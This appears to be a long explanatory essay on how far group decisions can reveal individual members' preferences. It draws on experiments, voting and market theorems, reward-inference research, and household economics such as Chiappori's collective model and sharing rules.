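People seem to judge members much better when they can see what each member does. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) asked 37 people to watch nine short scenes from a game in which three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. The hares stay still, and a hunter who catches one gets one point. The stags run away from nearby hunters, so at least two hunters have to corner a stag and enter its square together to catch it. They then split 20 points. The game ends at the first catch. At three moments in each scene, before any catch, participants rated whether each pair of hunters was cooperating.

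The researchers compared these ratings with a Bayesian model, which calculates how probable each possible set of teams is, given the hunters' moves. To do this, the model predicts what the hunters would do under each set of teams. Hunters on the same team plan as if one person controlled them all and wanted the highest total score. A hunter on her own chooses the best response to what she expects the others to do. The model can also combine these two kinds of planning. For example, A might plan against B and C, believing that they are working together. The researchers call the resulting structures Composable Team Hierarchies.

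The model then assumes about each hunter what preference learners assume about a single chooser, that the probability of a move rises exponentially with its value. Finally, it multiplies the probabilities:

P(teams | moves) ∝ P(teams) × P(first move | teams) × P(second move | teams) × …

Suppose B can step towards a stag that C is also approaching, or towards a hare. If B and C are a team, the step towards the stag is worth two points more than the step towards the hare, and B takes it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If B is hunting alone, the step towards the hare is worth one point more, and B steps towards the stag 27% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and sees one step towards the stag should put the probability of a team at 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. A second step towards the stag raises that probability to 91%.

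People's ratings followed the model's closely. A single move was often enough to reveal who was working together. In one scene, A seemed to be following B towards a stag and then turned back for a hare, and this reversal changed both the participants' answers and the model's. In another scene, people saw cooperation sooner than the model did, perhaps because they expected more cooperation from the start, while the model started with equal odds for every possibility. But people were generally slower than the model to reach a conclusion and less confident in it. When participants predicted the hunters' next moves, their predictions correlated with the model's at above 0.7. A rival model, in which hunters anticipate one another but never plan as a team, matched participants' predictions less well.

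The researchers measured how closely people's judgments matched the model's, not how often those judgments would be right about real hunters. Participants also inferred which hunters were working together rather than what they valued, since the game fixed what each catch was worth. They could see every hunter's moves in order and the moves each hunter could have made instead. Someone who learns only that the hunters caught a stag knows that at least two of them cooperated, but not which ones.

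### Language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether language models make the group attribution error. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) reports a "group attribution bias", but measures it by comparing how models judge men and women.

Language models appear to make a similar error about individuals. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) tested 45 models for overattribution, the tendency to explain behavior by character instead of circumstances. In one example, a well-qualified job candidate seems irritable, and the biased answer is to conclude that she is a poor fit instead of asking whether something is wrong. Microsoft's phi-4 gave biased answers about 51% of the time and its smaller Phi-3.5-mini about 62%. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases tested but increased overattribution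 by up to 8.8%. If newer models behave the same way, giving them a long description of a committee's procedures may not stop them from misjudging its members.

*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite inference, from members to outcomes. It gave models 240 invented scenarios with dialogue, a picture and the characters' private thoughts. GPT-5 correctly answered 76.7% of the questions about individuals' beliefs but only 45.0% of those about what the group would do, while people scored 91.7% and 89.2%. The researchers think models treat a group's behavior as the sum of its members' intentions. A model that reasoned backwards in the same way would assume that the members wanted whatever the group did. However, the experts who wrote the scenarios deliberately included points where adding up intentions gives the wrong answer, so the scores may exaggerate how often models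 would be wrong about ordinary groups. Newer models also outperform the ones tested.

Models can misread members even when given the whole discussion. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) compared a model's reading of restaurant-choice chats with the actual logs. The model overstated how cooperative people were. It classified 9.7% of neutral reactions as positive, but only 3.5% of positive ones as neutral. A preference learner that relied on these readings would sometimes record that a member wanted a restaurant when they had merely gone along with it.

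## How much can group outcomes alone reveal about the members?

Even an observer who avoids the group attribution error and has unlimited records runs into limits that come from arithmetic. Suppose two partners in a small firm are choosing between three offices. Each partner has a score for every office, and together they pick the office with the highest weighted average:

W = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂, with 0 < w < 1

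Here u₁ and u₂ are the partners' own scores and w is the first partner's decision weight. W is 10 for an office by the station, 6 for one by the canal and 0 for one in the suburbs. Suppose the observer knows all of this, including how the firm would choose between gambles. The 6 then means that the firm is indifferent between getting the canal office for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the station office and a 40% chance of the suburban one.

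Now pick any scores at all for the first partner. Solving the equation for the second partner gives

u₂ = (W − w·u₁)/(1 − w)

and this always has an answer, because 1 − w isn't zero. For every possible first partner there is a second who, combined with her, makes the firm behave exactly as it does. With equal weights, some of the possibilities are:

| First partner (station, canal, suburbs) | Second partner | First partner's view |
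|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 | 10, 6, 0 | Agrees with the firm |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15, 7, −5 | Doesn't care |
| 0, 6, 10 | 20, 6, −10 | Ranks the offices in the opposite order |

Even if each partner's scores must run from 0 for the worst office to 10 for the best, which rules out scores like 20 and −10, the first partner can still want the opposite of what the firm wants. Equal weights would exclude this, but suppose her weight is only 1/3. If she scores the station, canal and suburbs 0, 4 and 10, and the second partner scores them 10, 6 and 0, the weighted averages are 6.67, 5.33 and 3.33. The canal is still 60% of the way from the suburbs to the station, so the firm makes all the same choices, including those between gambles.

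The weights are just as hard to determine. If we start again with equal weights, double all the first partner's scores, lower her weight to 1/3 and raise her colleague's to 2/3, every office's weighted average becomes 4/3 of what it was, so the firm's choices stay the same. Those choices therefore can't show whether she has half the say, or a third of the say but cares twice as much. Her private choices wouldn't settle this either, because, as Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, if a utility function u fits someone's choices between gambles, so does au + b for any positive a and any b.

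### Harsanyi's theorem, forwards and backwards

It may seem arbitrary to assume that a group maximizes a weighted average, but the economist John Harsanyi derived this form from much weaker-looking conditions. The result, known as the aggregation theorem, goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three conditions in Greaves's version:

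- Each member's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk.
- The group's ranking obeys it too.
- If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if in addition some member strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

Any group that meets these conditions ranks gambles by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with positive weights. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, point out that if the third condition is weakened to require only that the group be indifferent when every member is, some weights can be zero or negative, so the group might ignore a member or even work against her. The weights may also not be unique. For instance, if two members have identical preferences, only their combined weight matters. The weights are unique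 only if, for each member, there is a pair of gambles that everyone else finds equally good but she does not.

Harsanyi was arguing about what an impartial person ought to want, and real groups sometimes break the third condition. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that small violations change the result only slightly. If a group breaks the unanimity conditions by no more than a given amount, its utility function lies within half that amount of a weighted sum.

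So the theorem is a reasonable guide for inferring a group's preferences from its members' preferences, but it rules out almost nothing about the members when only the group's preferences are known. The two partners satisfy all three conditions in every row of the table. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds that once members' preferences are diverse enough, any group preference that obeys expected utility theory is a linear combination of theirs, though some of the weights may have to be negative.

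Economists can avoid comparing units of utility by averaging choices instead. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), how often a group chooses an option is a weighted average of how often each member would choose it. This helps the observer a little, because frequencies can't be below 0% or above 100%. If two members with equal weight jointly choose the station in 60% of cases, their individual frequencies add up to 120%, so each must be between 20% and 100%.

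### What votes and markets can hide

Majority voting allows almost as wide a range of group outcomes. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that it can produce any pattern of wins and ties between pairs of options on a finite list. For every such pattern, there is a group of voters, each ranking all the options without ties, whose majority votes produce it exactly. This holds even for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

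The proof adds two voters for each pair of options that needs a winner. To make A beat B, the first voter ranks A, then B, then all the other options in some order. The second ranks the other options in the reverse order, then A, then B. Both voters prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. With m options, at most m(m − 1)/2 pairs need a winner, so m(m − 1) voters are enough.

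The same trick shows that an observer can't infer any individual member's ranking from the observed pattern. She could have any ranking, because a colleague with the reverse ranking would cancel her vote on every pair, and McGarvey's voters would still produce the pattern.

The theorem assumes that the observer doesn't know how many voters there are and has no reason to exclude any ranking. If she knows the group's size, she can sometimes infer more. Erdös and Moser reduced the number of voters needed to roughly m/log m, and a counting argument shows that some patterns require about that many. So a small committee that votes on a long enough list of options can't produce every pattern.

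In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu found a similar result for markets. Their theorem is about excess demand, meaning how much of each good people want beyond what they already own, at each possible list of prices. If consumers are rational, total excess demand has three properties:

- It changes continuously with prices.
- It stays the same if all prices double.
- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell (Walras's law).

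In his 1974 version of the result, Debreu proved that rationality implies essentially nothing else. For any function with the three properties, there is an economy with as many consumers as goods whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices where no good is close to free relative to the others. Every consumer in it has continuous preferences, always wants more, and prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one.

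Total demand for bread can rise with its price even when consumers are sensible, because a higher price makes people who own bread richer and people who have to buy it poorer. Whether demand rises or falls depends on who owns what and how each person spends extra income, and the theorem doesn't restrict either. But Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that when an observer can see what each person owns as well as the prices, there are patterns that rational consumers can't produce.

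### Patterns that do rule something out

Pooled choices between pairs of options can also rule out some populations, but shares that look irrational can come from consistent people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, considers the shares of people who choose A over B, B over C, and A over C. Three equal groups that rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB produce shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These look irrational because most people choose A over B and B over C, yet most choose C over A, even though everyone in the groups is consistent.

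No population of people with consistent rankings can produce shares of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C, though these shares look more sensible. At most 10% of people rank B above A, and at most 10% rank C above B. At least 80% must therefore rank A above B above C, so at least 80% should choose A over C. Si proves that the shares remain impossible even if people choose somewhat randomly, as long as the randomness depends only on how much better they find one option than the other. An observer who sees 60% can conclude that something else affects the choices, perhaps that A and C are hard to compare.

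In a snack experiment that Si uses as an example, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. These results don't fit a single typical consumer, whose preference should be strongest between the best and worst snacks. They would make sense if 39% of people liked fruit snacks most, and Si finds that such differences in taste explain the data better than difficulty of comparison does.

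Choices from longer menus can test whether a group votes at all, but not how many votes it requires. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) borrows an example from earlier work in which a mother has to rent a film for two children. She considers any film that is at least one child's favorite, then flips a coin. The paper compares rules like hers, under which one supporter is enough, with rules that require more than half the voters or any other fixed share. A pattern of choices that fits one of these rules fits all of them. The test is whether every option acceptable on a long menu stays acceptable on any shorter menu that includes it.

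The voters can have preferences much odder than a ranking, and the number of voters can differ from rule to rule. An observer who knows how many people voted and trusts them to be consistent may be able to tell the rules apart.

### One percentage, four populations

The outcomes of many groups can reveal how common a preference is in the population their members come from. Suppose thousands of three-person groups choose between A and B, their members come independently from the same population, and 78.4% of the groups choose A. If the groups decide by majority and a share p of the population favors A, then the share of groups choosing A is 3p² − 2p³, by the earlier formula for a three-person committee's approval rate. Setting this equal to 0.784 gives p = 0.7, so 70% of the population favors A.

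The observer can also calculate the probability that a member of a group that chose A favored A herself. The probability that she favors A and at least one of her two colleagues does too is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.637. Dividing this by 0.784, the probability that the group chooses A, gives 0.8125. If the group chose B, the probability that she favored A is still 29%.

These inferences assume majority rule. If one randomly chosen member decides for each group, the same 78.4% means that 78.4% of the population favors A. Two other rules shift the estimate further.

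| What it takes for a group to choose A | Population share favoring A | Chance that a member of a group that chose A favors it | Share of five-person groups that would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter | 40% | 51% | 92% |
| A majority | 70% | 81% | 84% |
| A random member's support | 78% | 86% | 78% |
| Everyone's support | 92% | 100% | 67% |

So either a minority or nearly everyone may prefer A, and observing more groups of three wouldn't show which, no matter how many there were. Observing some groups of five as well would, as the last column shows, if they used the same rule and came from the same population.

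People often join groups with others who think as they do. Under majority rule, each three-person group that chose A has two or three supporters of A, and each group that chose B has none or one. If we assume nothing about how people sort themselves into groups, the share of the population that supports A could be anywhere from 52% to 86%.

Psychologists can describe such calculations in general terms using social decision scheme theory, which James Davis introduced in 1973. A decision scheme lists how likely a group is to choose an option for each way its members might be divided beforehand. When 70% of people favor A, groups of three have three supporters 34.3% of the time, two 44.1%, one 18.9% and none 2.7%. The scheme for majority rule is 1, 1, 0, 0, and the scheme for letting a randomly chosen member decide is 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0. The share of groups that will choose A is the sum of each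 frequency multiplied by the matching entry in the scheme. Someone who observes only outcomes knows just that sum and would have to recover both the frequencies and the scheme from it.

Researchers can learn how a group combines its members' preferences if they ask members what they want before the group meets. Emamgholizadeh and colleagues did something similar with 79 groups (282 people) choosing a travel destination. They fitted a statistical model to the members' ratings and the groups' choices. The model predicted the choices of new groups better than fixed rules such as averaging, and better than people who had seen the members' preferences.

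### Sixty percent of the firm

Similar problems arise when an observer knows a total and wants to learn about part of it. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern across groups also holds for the individuals in them. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson pointed out that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than other residents. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

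Simple bounds show how much a total does reveal. Suppose 60% of a firm's staff support a plan and half the staff are engineers. If e is the share of engineers who support it and o is the share of everyone else, then

0.5e + 0.5o = 0.6

so e = 1.2 − o. Since o lies between 0 and 1, between 20% and 100% of engineers support the plan. The range depends on how much of the firm they make up. If 90% of the staff were engineers, it would be 56% to 67%. If only 10% were, the total would reveal nothing about them.

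Now suppose the firm has two departments of equal size. Engineers make up 20% of the first, where support is 50%, and 80% of the second, where support is 70%. These figures alone don't establish that engineers like the plan more. That would follow if the rate of support within each group were the same in both departments, in which case the rates would be about 77% for engineers and 43% for everyone else.

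But the same figures fit a firm in which engineers like the plan less than their colleagues do. In the first department, none of the engineers and 62.5% of the others support the plan. In the second, 62.5% of the engineers and all of the others do. Across both departments, 50% of engineers and 70% of everyone else support it. Perhaps the second department will benefit from the plan, and its engineers support it only for that reason.

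Even without the assumption of equal rates, the department figures narrow the possible range of support among the firm's engineers from 20–100% to 50–90%. In the second department, between 62.5% and 87.5% of engineers must support the plan. In the first, any share is possible, but few engineers work there.

### Did they want it, or get it wrong?

If a three-member committee keeps funding a failing project, that outcome alone doesn't show what the members value. They may value the project for its own sake, or they may misjudge its chances. Perhaps two of them want to stop, but the rules require all three to agree.

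In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat a general form of this problem for one person. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents goals, and a "planner", which turns those goals into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't identify the reward function from behavior alone, because every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the same behavior. For example, someone who loses every game of chess may be a poor player who wants to win or an excellent one who wants to lose. For a group, the planner also includes the decision rule.

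Scientists normally choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they argue that it picks out the wrong ones. Three very simple explanations are always available:

- The person wants nothing and acts as she does out of habit.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly good at getting what she wants.
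- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly bad at it.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior has to specify which of her habits are mistakes, so it is probably longer than one that doesn't. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length in which she wants the opposite. Whatever a system does on her behalf, under some reward function compatible with her behavior the result is at least half as bad as the worst the system could have done.

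Critics have replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion physicists don't draw, since a law that merely lists every event would also "explain" the history of the universe. The sensible explanation of a person may be long, but it may still be the shortest one that generates her behavior if something like goals and methods of pursuing them really does produce that behavior.

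This is a fair objection to the first part of the argument, since the paper doesn't prove that the sensible explanation is longer. The objection is weaker against the reversed explanation. A strict preference for simplicity might favor one of the two by a few symbols of code, but that is weak evidence about whether someone loves or hates what she is doing. Both explanations also predict the same behavior. That would be enough for physicists, who mainly need correct predictions, but a preference learner has to decide which part of the explanation describes what the person wants.

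Armstrong and Mindermann's own solution is to add what they call normative assumptions. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of how people act almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what they want.

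Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a model to predict people's goals from their behavior, however clumsy, using examples from tasks where the goal is already known. With enough examples, the method approaches the best inference the behavior allows, as long as new people behave like those in the examples. To apply this to committees, researchers would need many committees whose members' values they already knew.

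An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options, learns from how well they seem to work, and may misperceive the results. If a tool works half the time and the user remembers 40% of its failures as successes, she will treat it as though it worked 70% of the time. An AI system that sees only her choices can't distinguish her from an unbiased user whose tool does work 70% of the time, however long it watches.

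Confirmation bias is different because the more the user already trusts the tool, the more failures she explains away. If the system makes a trusted tool fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will eventually stop using it, while a strongly biased one will continue. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of failures can distinguish the two with any desired reliability, if the user initially trusts the tool enough. The test doesn't work for someone who only overlooks some successes, because she sees forced failures the same way an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether confirmation bias could ever be detected by watching the user without intervening.

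### Evidence that narrows the range

Rawat and Rust describe a proof that an observer who knows how a single person plans can determine her rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. Inferring rewards is harder with several people because each person's best action may depend on what the others do.

An observer can learn more about a group by seeing parts of it decide. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Jens from the earlier committee would individually spend $0, $50,000 and $100,000 on a project, and the observer models each joint decision as a weighted average of those amounts. If Ruth and Omar settle on $25,000, and Omar and Jens settle on $75,000, all three have equal weight, so Ruth and Jens should settle on $50,000. If they settle on $37,500 instead, no fixed set of weights fits all three decisions, so the weighted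 average is the wrong model.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the observer knows the joint preference of every subgroup, including each member alone. They also assume that whenever two separate subgroups agree about a pair of options, the combined group agrees with them, and strictly prefers an option if either subgroup does. If the members' preferences are varied enough and share some minimal agreement, a single set of weights works for every subgroup, and it is unique apart from a common scale. However, an observer who knows what each member would choose alone does not need the weights to find out what the members want. Household economists use methods that require less information, such as looking for purchases that only one partner uses.

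Separate decisions on the same information are also revealing. In an example from Deb and Renou (2021), two employers read the same files on three men and three women. The first employer invites two of the men to an interview, and the second invites only one of those two. The second invites two of the women, and the first invites only one of those two. If both employers want productive staff and draw the same conclusions from the files, the second needs more convincing than the first to invite a man, but less to invite a woman. So at least one of them applies a different standard to men and women, though the choices don't show which. But if each employer might also have private information, any set of decisions would be consistent with both having the same preferences.

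When the evidence fits more than one reward function, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend keeping all those that fit and choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Most existing methods pick one that fits and treat it as the true one. By the same approach, the safest estimate of the engineers' support is 60% given only the firm's total, and it could be wrong by up to 40 points. With the department figures, the estimate is 70% and the largest possible error falls to 20 points. How much this improvement matters depends on the decision. If the firm needs the support of only a fifth of its engineers to go ahead, the total alone is enough to decide.

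## How do economists recover each person's preferences from household spending?

A budget survey might record that a couple spent $3,000 last month, including $1,000 on rent, but not who ate the food or who wanted the bigger flat. Partners with almost any preferences could have made the same joint choices, so economists also look at how spending changes when prices, wages and incomes change, and they make assumptions about how couples decide.

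For much of the twentieth century, economists avoided the problem by treating the household as one person with one set of preferences. This "unitary" model makes two testable predictions. The first, income pooling, is that what a household buys should depend on its total income, not on which partner receives the money. The second, Slutsky symmetry, concerns how price changes affect purchases of other goods. If the price of wine rises by a dollar and the household receives just enough extra money to make up for it, the change in the amount of bread it buys should equal the change in the amount of wine it would buy if the price of bread had risen by a dollar instead, again with compensation.

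Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested both predictions on Canadian spending surveys. They rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone, which suggests that the problem is having two people in the household, not the theory of choice itself. They also rejected income pooling for couples. The review *Individual-Level Inequality* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2026) gives a British example in which spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's when child allowance went to mothers.

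### Two people and one budget

In 1988 the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed what economists now call the collective model. Each partner has her or his own preferences, and the only assumption about how they decide is that the result is Pareto efficient. This means that they never settle for a plan when another one they could afford would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. A version with shared goods looks like this:

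maximize u₁(c₁, L₁, Q) + μ·u₂(c₂, L₂, Q)

subject to c₁ + c₂ + Q + r₁L₁ + r₂L₂ ≤ y + r₁T + r₂T

The c's are what each partner consumes privately, the L's are hours of leisure, and Q is spending that benefits both, such as rent. Each partner has T hours available and could earn r an hour, so an hour of leisure costs r in lost wages. y is income that doesn't come from work, and μ is the second partner's decision weight relative to the first's.

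If μ never changes, the couple behaves like one person and the unitary model is correct. But μ may depend on wages, prices and who brings in the money. It may also depend on distribution factors, which affect the partners' weights but not their preferences or their budget. Examples include divorce laws and the ratio of women to men in the local marriage market.

Good distribution factors are hard to find. Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994), in *Income and Outcomes*, found that spending on each partner in childless Canadian couples depended on the partners' relative incomes and ages. Relative age may affect how much influence each partner has over spending, but people's tastes also change with age, so it isn't a clean distribution factor.

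The collective model still restricts what a couple can do. Let Sᵢⱼ be the effect of the price of good j on purchases of good i, after compensation. For a single chooser, Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ. For a couple, the condition is

Sᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ

where M is symmetric, as it would be for one person. The number bⱼ measures how far the price of good j shifts the balance between the partners, and aᵢ measures how such a shift changes purchases of good i. The extra term is this simple because the balance between two people is a single number. Whichever price changes it, purchases respond in the same proportions. (With only two or three goods, any asymmetry fits this pattern, so a test needs a longer list.)

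The same logic applies to distribution factors. If a small change in divorce law raises spending on women's clothing by $4 and lowers spending on men's by $2, then a change in the sex ratio that raises spending on women's clothing by $2 must lower spending on men's by $1.

Browning and Chiappori tested the collective restrictions on their Canadian couples and could not reject any of them. This result supports the collective model less than it seems to, because the model allows everything the unitary model allows and more. Passing such a test does not necessarily show that couples cooperate, either. According to *Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households*, if researchers can only compare households with different incomes and distribution factors, any spending pattern that fits a model of partners who don't cooperate also fits a collective model.

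### Who gets what

An efficient couple behaves as if the partners first divided their money and then each spent their own part as they liked. The sharing rule describes this division and how it changes with wages, incomes and distribution factors. Real couples need not actually divide their money this way, since the equivalence is only mathematical.

Shared goods complicate the division of spending. Suppose the couple with the $1,000 rent spends $800 on things only she uses and $1,200 on things only he uses. She would pay up to 70 cents for another dollar's worth of housing, and he would pay up to 30 cents. In an efficient household these amounts, called Lindahl prices, add up to a dollar. If they came to more, the couple would do better to rent a bigger flat. At these prices her share is $800 plus $700 of the rent, or half of the $3,000 total, although she gets only 40% of the private spending.

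A sharing rule also has an advantage over a decision weight, because a share in dollars doesn't depend on the scale used for each partner's utility.

Surveys that ask who consumes what don't solve the problem. In surveys of Dutch and Japanese couples that Cherchye and colleagues describe, about 79% of household spending went to things the family shared. Such surveys can show that a couple spends a lot on housing, but not which partner values it more.

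### Three ways to work backwards

The 2026 review distinguishes three strategies for recovering what the survey leaves out. All of them assume that couples are efficient.

| Strategy | Further assumptions | What researchers observe | What they recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential | Behavior changes smoothly, and each partner has a good, such as leisure, that matters only to that partner | Working hours or purchases across many wages, prices and incomes, plus a distribution factor if there are shared goods | Preferences, and the sharing rule up to a constant |
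| Revealed preference | Each partner's choices are consistent | Household purchases at different prices | A range of possible preferences and shares |
| Preference similarity | Partners' tastes resemble those of single people, or each other's | Purchases by singles and couples, or spending on one suitable good for each person | Resource shares, and preferences if data on singles supply them |

The differential strategy relies on his wage having no direct effect on how she wants to divide her time. If his raise changes her working hours, it must have changed her share of the household's money. Suppose all consumption is private, a €1 rise in his hourly wage cuts her working week by one hour, and an extra €100 a week from investments cuts it by two hours. His raise then had the same effect on her share as an extra €50 a week of investment income.

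His working hours give a similar equation for a change in her wage. That makes two equations for three unknowns, namely how her share responds to her wage, his wage and investment income. The remaining information comes from requiring that, after both wages rise, her share is the same whichever rose first.

When couples also share goods, a raise may change how much they spend on those goods, which affects both partners. Researchers then need a distribution factor to hold that spending fixed. For example, they might compare couples who have different wages but spend the same amount on their children because a difference in the distribution factor offsets the difference in wages. Researchers usually combine data from many couples and assume that those with the same recorded characteristics have the same preferences. The results therefore describe a type of couple, and a particular wife's preferences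 may differ from them.

Economists can recover the sharing rule only up to an unknown constant, because changes in behavior reveal changes in shares but not their levels. The method might show that a wife's share rose by €25 a week without showing whether it rose from €200 or €400. Cherchye and colleagues call the constant irrelevant to welfare, since it doesn't affect comparisons based on changes in shares or on the utilities the model recovers. But someone who wants to know whether the wife is below the poverty line needs the level.

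Chiappori showed that the strategy still recovers the sharing rule if partners care about each other's well-being, as long as they don't mind how the other achieves it. But the strategy can't recover how much they care, because a husband who gives his wife half the money out of love may behave exactly like a selfish husband whose wife bargains well.

### Ruling out some divisions

The revealed preference strategy starts from a rule of consistency rather than assuming a particular formula for people's tastes. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she shouldn't later buy the second when the first is cheaper.

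Suppose a couple buys only shirts and fish, and only the wife wears shirts. In January shirts cost $20 each and fish costs $10 a kilo, and the couple buys four shirts and one kilo of fish. In February the prices swap, and the couple spends $100 on two shirts and four kilos of fish. Nobody recorded who ate the fish. The wife's share of the February spending could be anywhere from 20%, if she ate none of the fish, to 100%, if she ate all of it.

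Now suppose she ate three kilos in February. At January prices, her two shirts and three kilos would have cost $70. Her four January shirts alone cost $80, so she could have afforded the February bundle in January but chose a different one. In February she spent $80 on her bundle, although the January one would have cost at most $60, so her choices in the two months are inconsistent. The same inconsistency arises for any amount above two kilos, so her share of the February spending was between 20% and 60%.

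A computer does this for many goods and dates. It searches for ways to divide the private purchases and assign Lindahl prices to the shared ones so that both partners' choices are consistent. If it finds none, the couple fails the test. If it finds many, the highest and lowest shares among them become the bounds.

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2012), in *Sharing rule identification for general collective consumption models*, obtained much narrower bounds by estimating what American couples would buy at any combination of prices and incomes, then applying the consistency rule to all those estimated purchases instead of a handful of observed ones. For more than 75% of couples, the upper and lower bounds on a partner's share were less than five percentage points apart. The method needs neither a distribution factor nor information about which goods are private, but much of its precision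 depends on estimates of what couples would buy at prices they never faced.

Researchers can also narrow the range by looking at the marriage market. If a marriage is stable, neither partner could do better alone or with someone else who would also gain from the switch. Researchers can rule out divisions that would give either partner a reason to leave. This method requires only one observation per couple and lets everyone's preferences differ, but it assumes that people leave when they would be better off and that researchers know whom each person could have married.

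### Reading shares from clothes

Under the preference-similarity strategy, economists use other people's purchases to help infer a person's preferences. In the original version, they estimate men's and women's tastes from single people's purchases, assume that these tastes don't change when people form couples, and work out which sharing rule would produce the couples' purchases. They also estimate how much a couple can share each good, since two people can use one sofa but need separate toothbrushes.

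In 2013 Geoffrey Dunbar, Arthur Lewbel and Krishna Pendakur published a method that does not need data on single people. It requires an assignable good, which is a private good for which the researcher can observe each person's consumption. Clothing is the usual choice because many surveys record men's, women's and children's clothes separately.

Suppose each adult i receives a share ηᵢ of household spending y, and that this share doesn't depend on how much the household spends. Out of her own resources, ηᵢy, she spends the following fraction on clothes:

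αᵢ + β ln(ηᵢy)

The α's can differ, so one partner may simply like clothes more. The similarity assumption is that β is the same for both: a given percentage increase in their own resources changes the fraction each spends on clothes by the same amount. To turn her fraction into a fraction of the whole household's spending, we multiply it by ηᵢ:

Wᵢ = ηᵢ(αᵢ + β ln ηᵢ) + ηᵢβ ln y

A researcher can observe Wᵢ and y. Comparing households with different total spending gives the slope of Wᵢ against ln y, which is ηᵢβ. The two adults' slopes add up to β(η₁ + η₂), which equals β because the shares add up to one. If the slopes are 0.03 and 0.02, β is 0.05, so the first adult's share is 0.03/0.05, or 60%, and the second's is 40%.

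This calculation uses only how each person's spending on clothes responds to the household's budget, not how much they spend. If people spend the same fraction of their resources on clothes whatever those resources are, both slopes are zero and the method provides no information.

The result also depends heavily on β being the same for both partners. If β were 0.06 for the first adult and 0.04 for the second, the same slopes would mean the couple shared equally. Economists can't distinguish these cases using the clothing data. Dunbar and colleagues propose the alternative assumption that people of the same kind, such as women, respond similarly in households of different types.

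The method is also limited for inferring values because it shows how much each person received, but not what they would have liked to do with the rest of the household's money. A wife may have a 40% share because she insisted on keeping that much for herself or because she wanted her husband to have more.

### Inequality inside the home

Official statistics usually adjust a household's spending for its size and then treat everyone in it as equally well off. In *Consumption Inequality and Intra-household Allocations*, Lise and Seitz (2011) used a collective model to estimate the inequality this misses within UK households between 1968 and 2001. They found that the usual method understated consumption inequality at the start of the period by 50%. Inequality within households later fell while inequality between households rose. They attribute two-thirds of the fall, and between a quarter and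 a half of the rise, to people increasingly marrying partners with similar wages and working hours.

Poverty figures change too. By the World Bank's $2-a-day measure, which assumes equal sharing, 91% of people in Dunbar and colleagues' Malawian data were poor. With estimated shares, the figures were about 60% for men, 85% for women and more than 95% for children. In the American study that used bounds, 11% of couples were below the poverty line for two people, while 16% to 20% of individuals were below the line for one. (The 2026 review gives 15% to 18% for the version published in 2015.)

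All of these figures come from models. To check them, researchers need couples whose members they have also observed separately.

### Couples in Nairobi

*Feed the children* (Cherchye, Chiappori and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 424 married couples from two poor settlements in Nairobi. Each spouse first made 11 choices alone, dividing a sum between cash for themselves and nutritious meals for one of their children. The couple then made the same 11 choices together, and also had to divide any cash between them.

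If parents don't cooperate, each has a reason to leave the other to pay for the meals. A couple should then spend less on the child than either parent would if they controlled the whole sum. One parent paying for everything could be an exception, but the researchers thought this unlikely here. The prediction held in fewer than 5% of cases. On average, wives gave 32% of the money to the child, husbands gave 37%, and couples gave 35%, which is the kind of compromise the collective model predicts.

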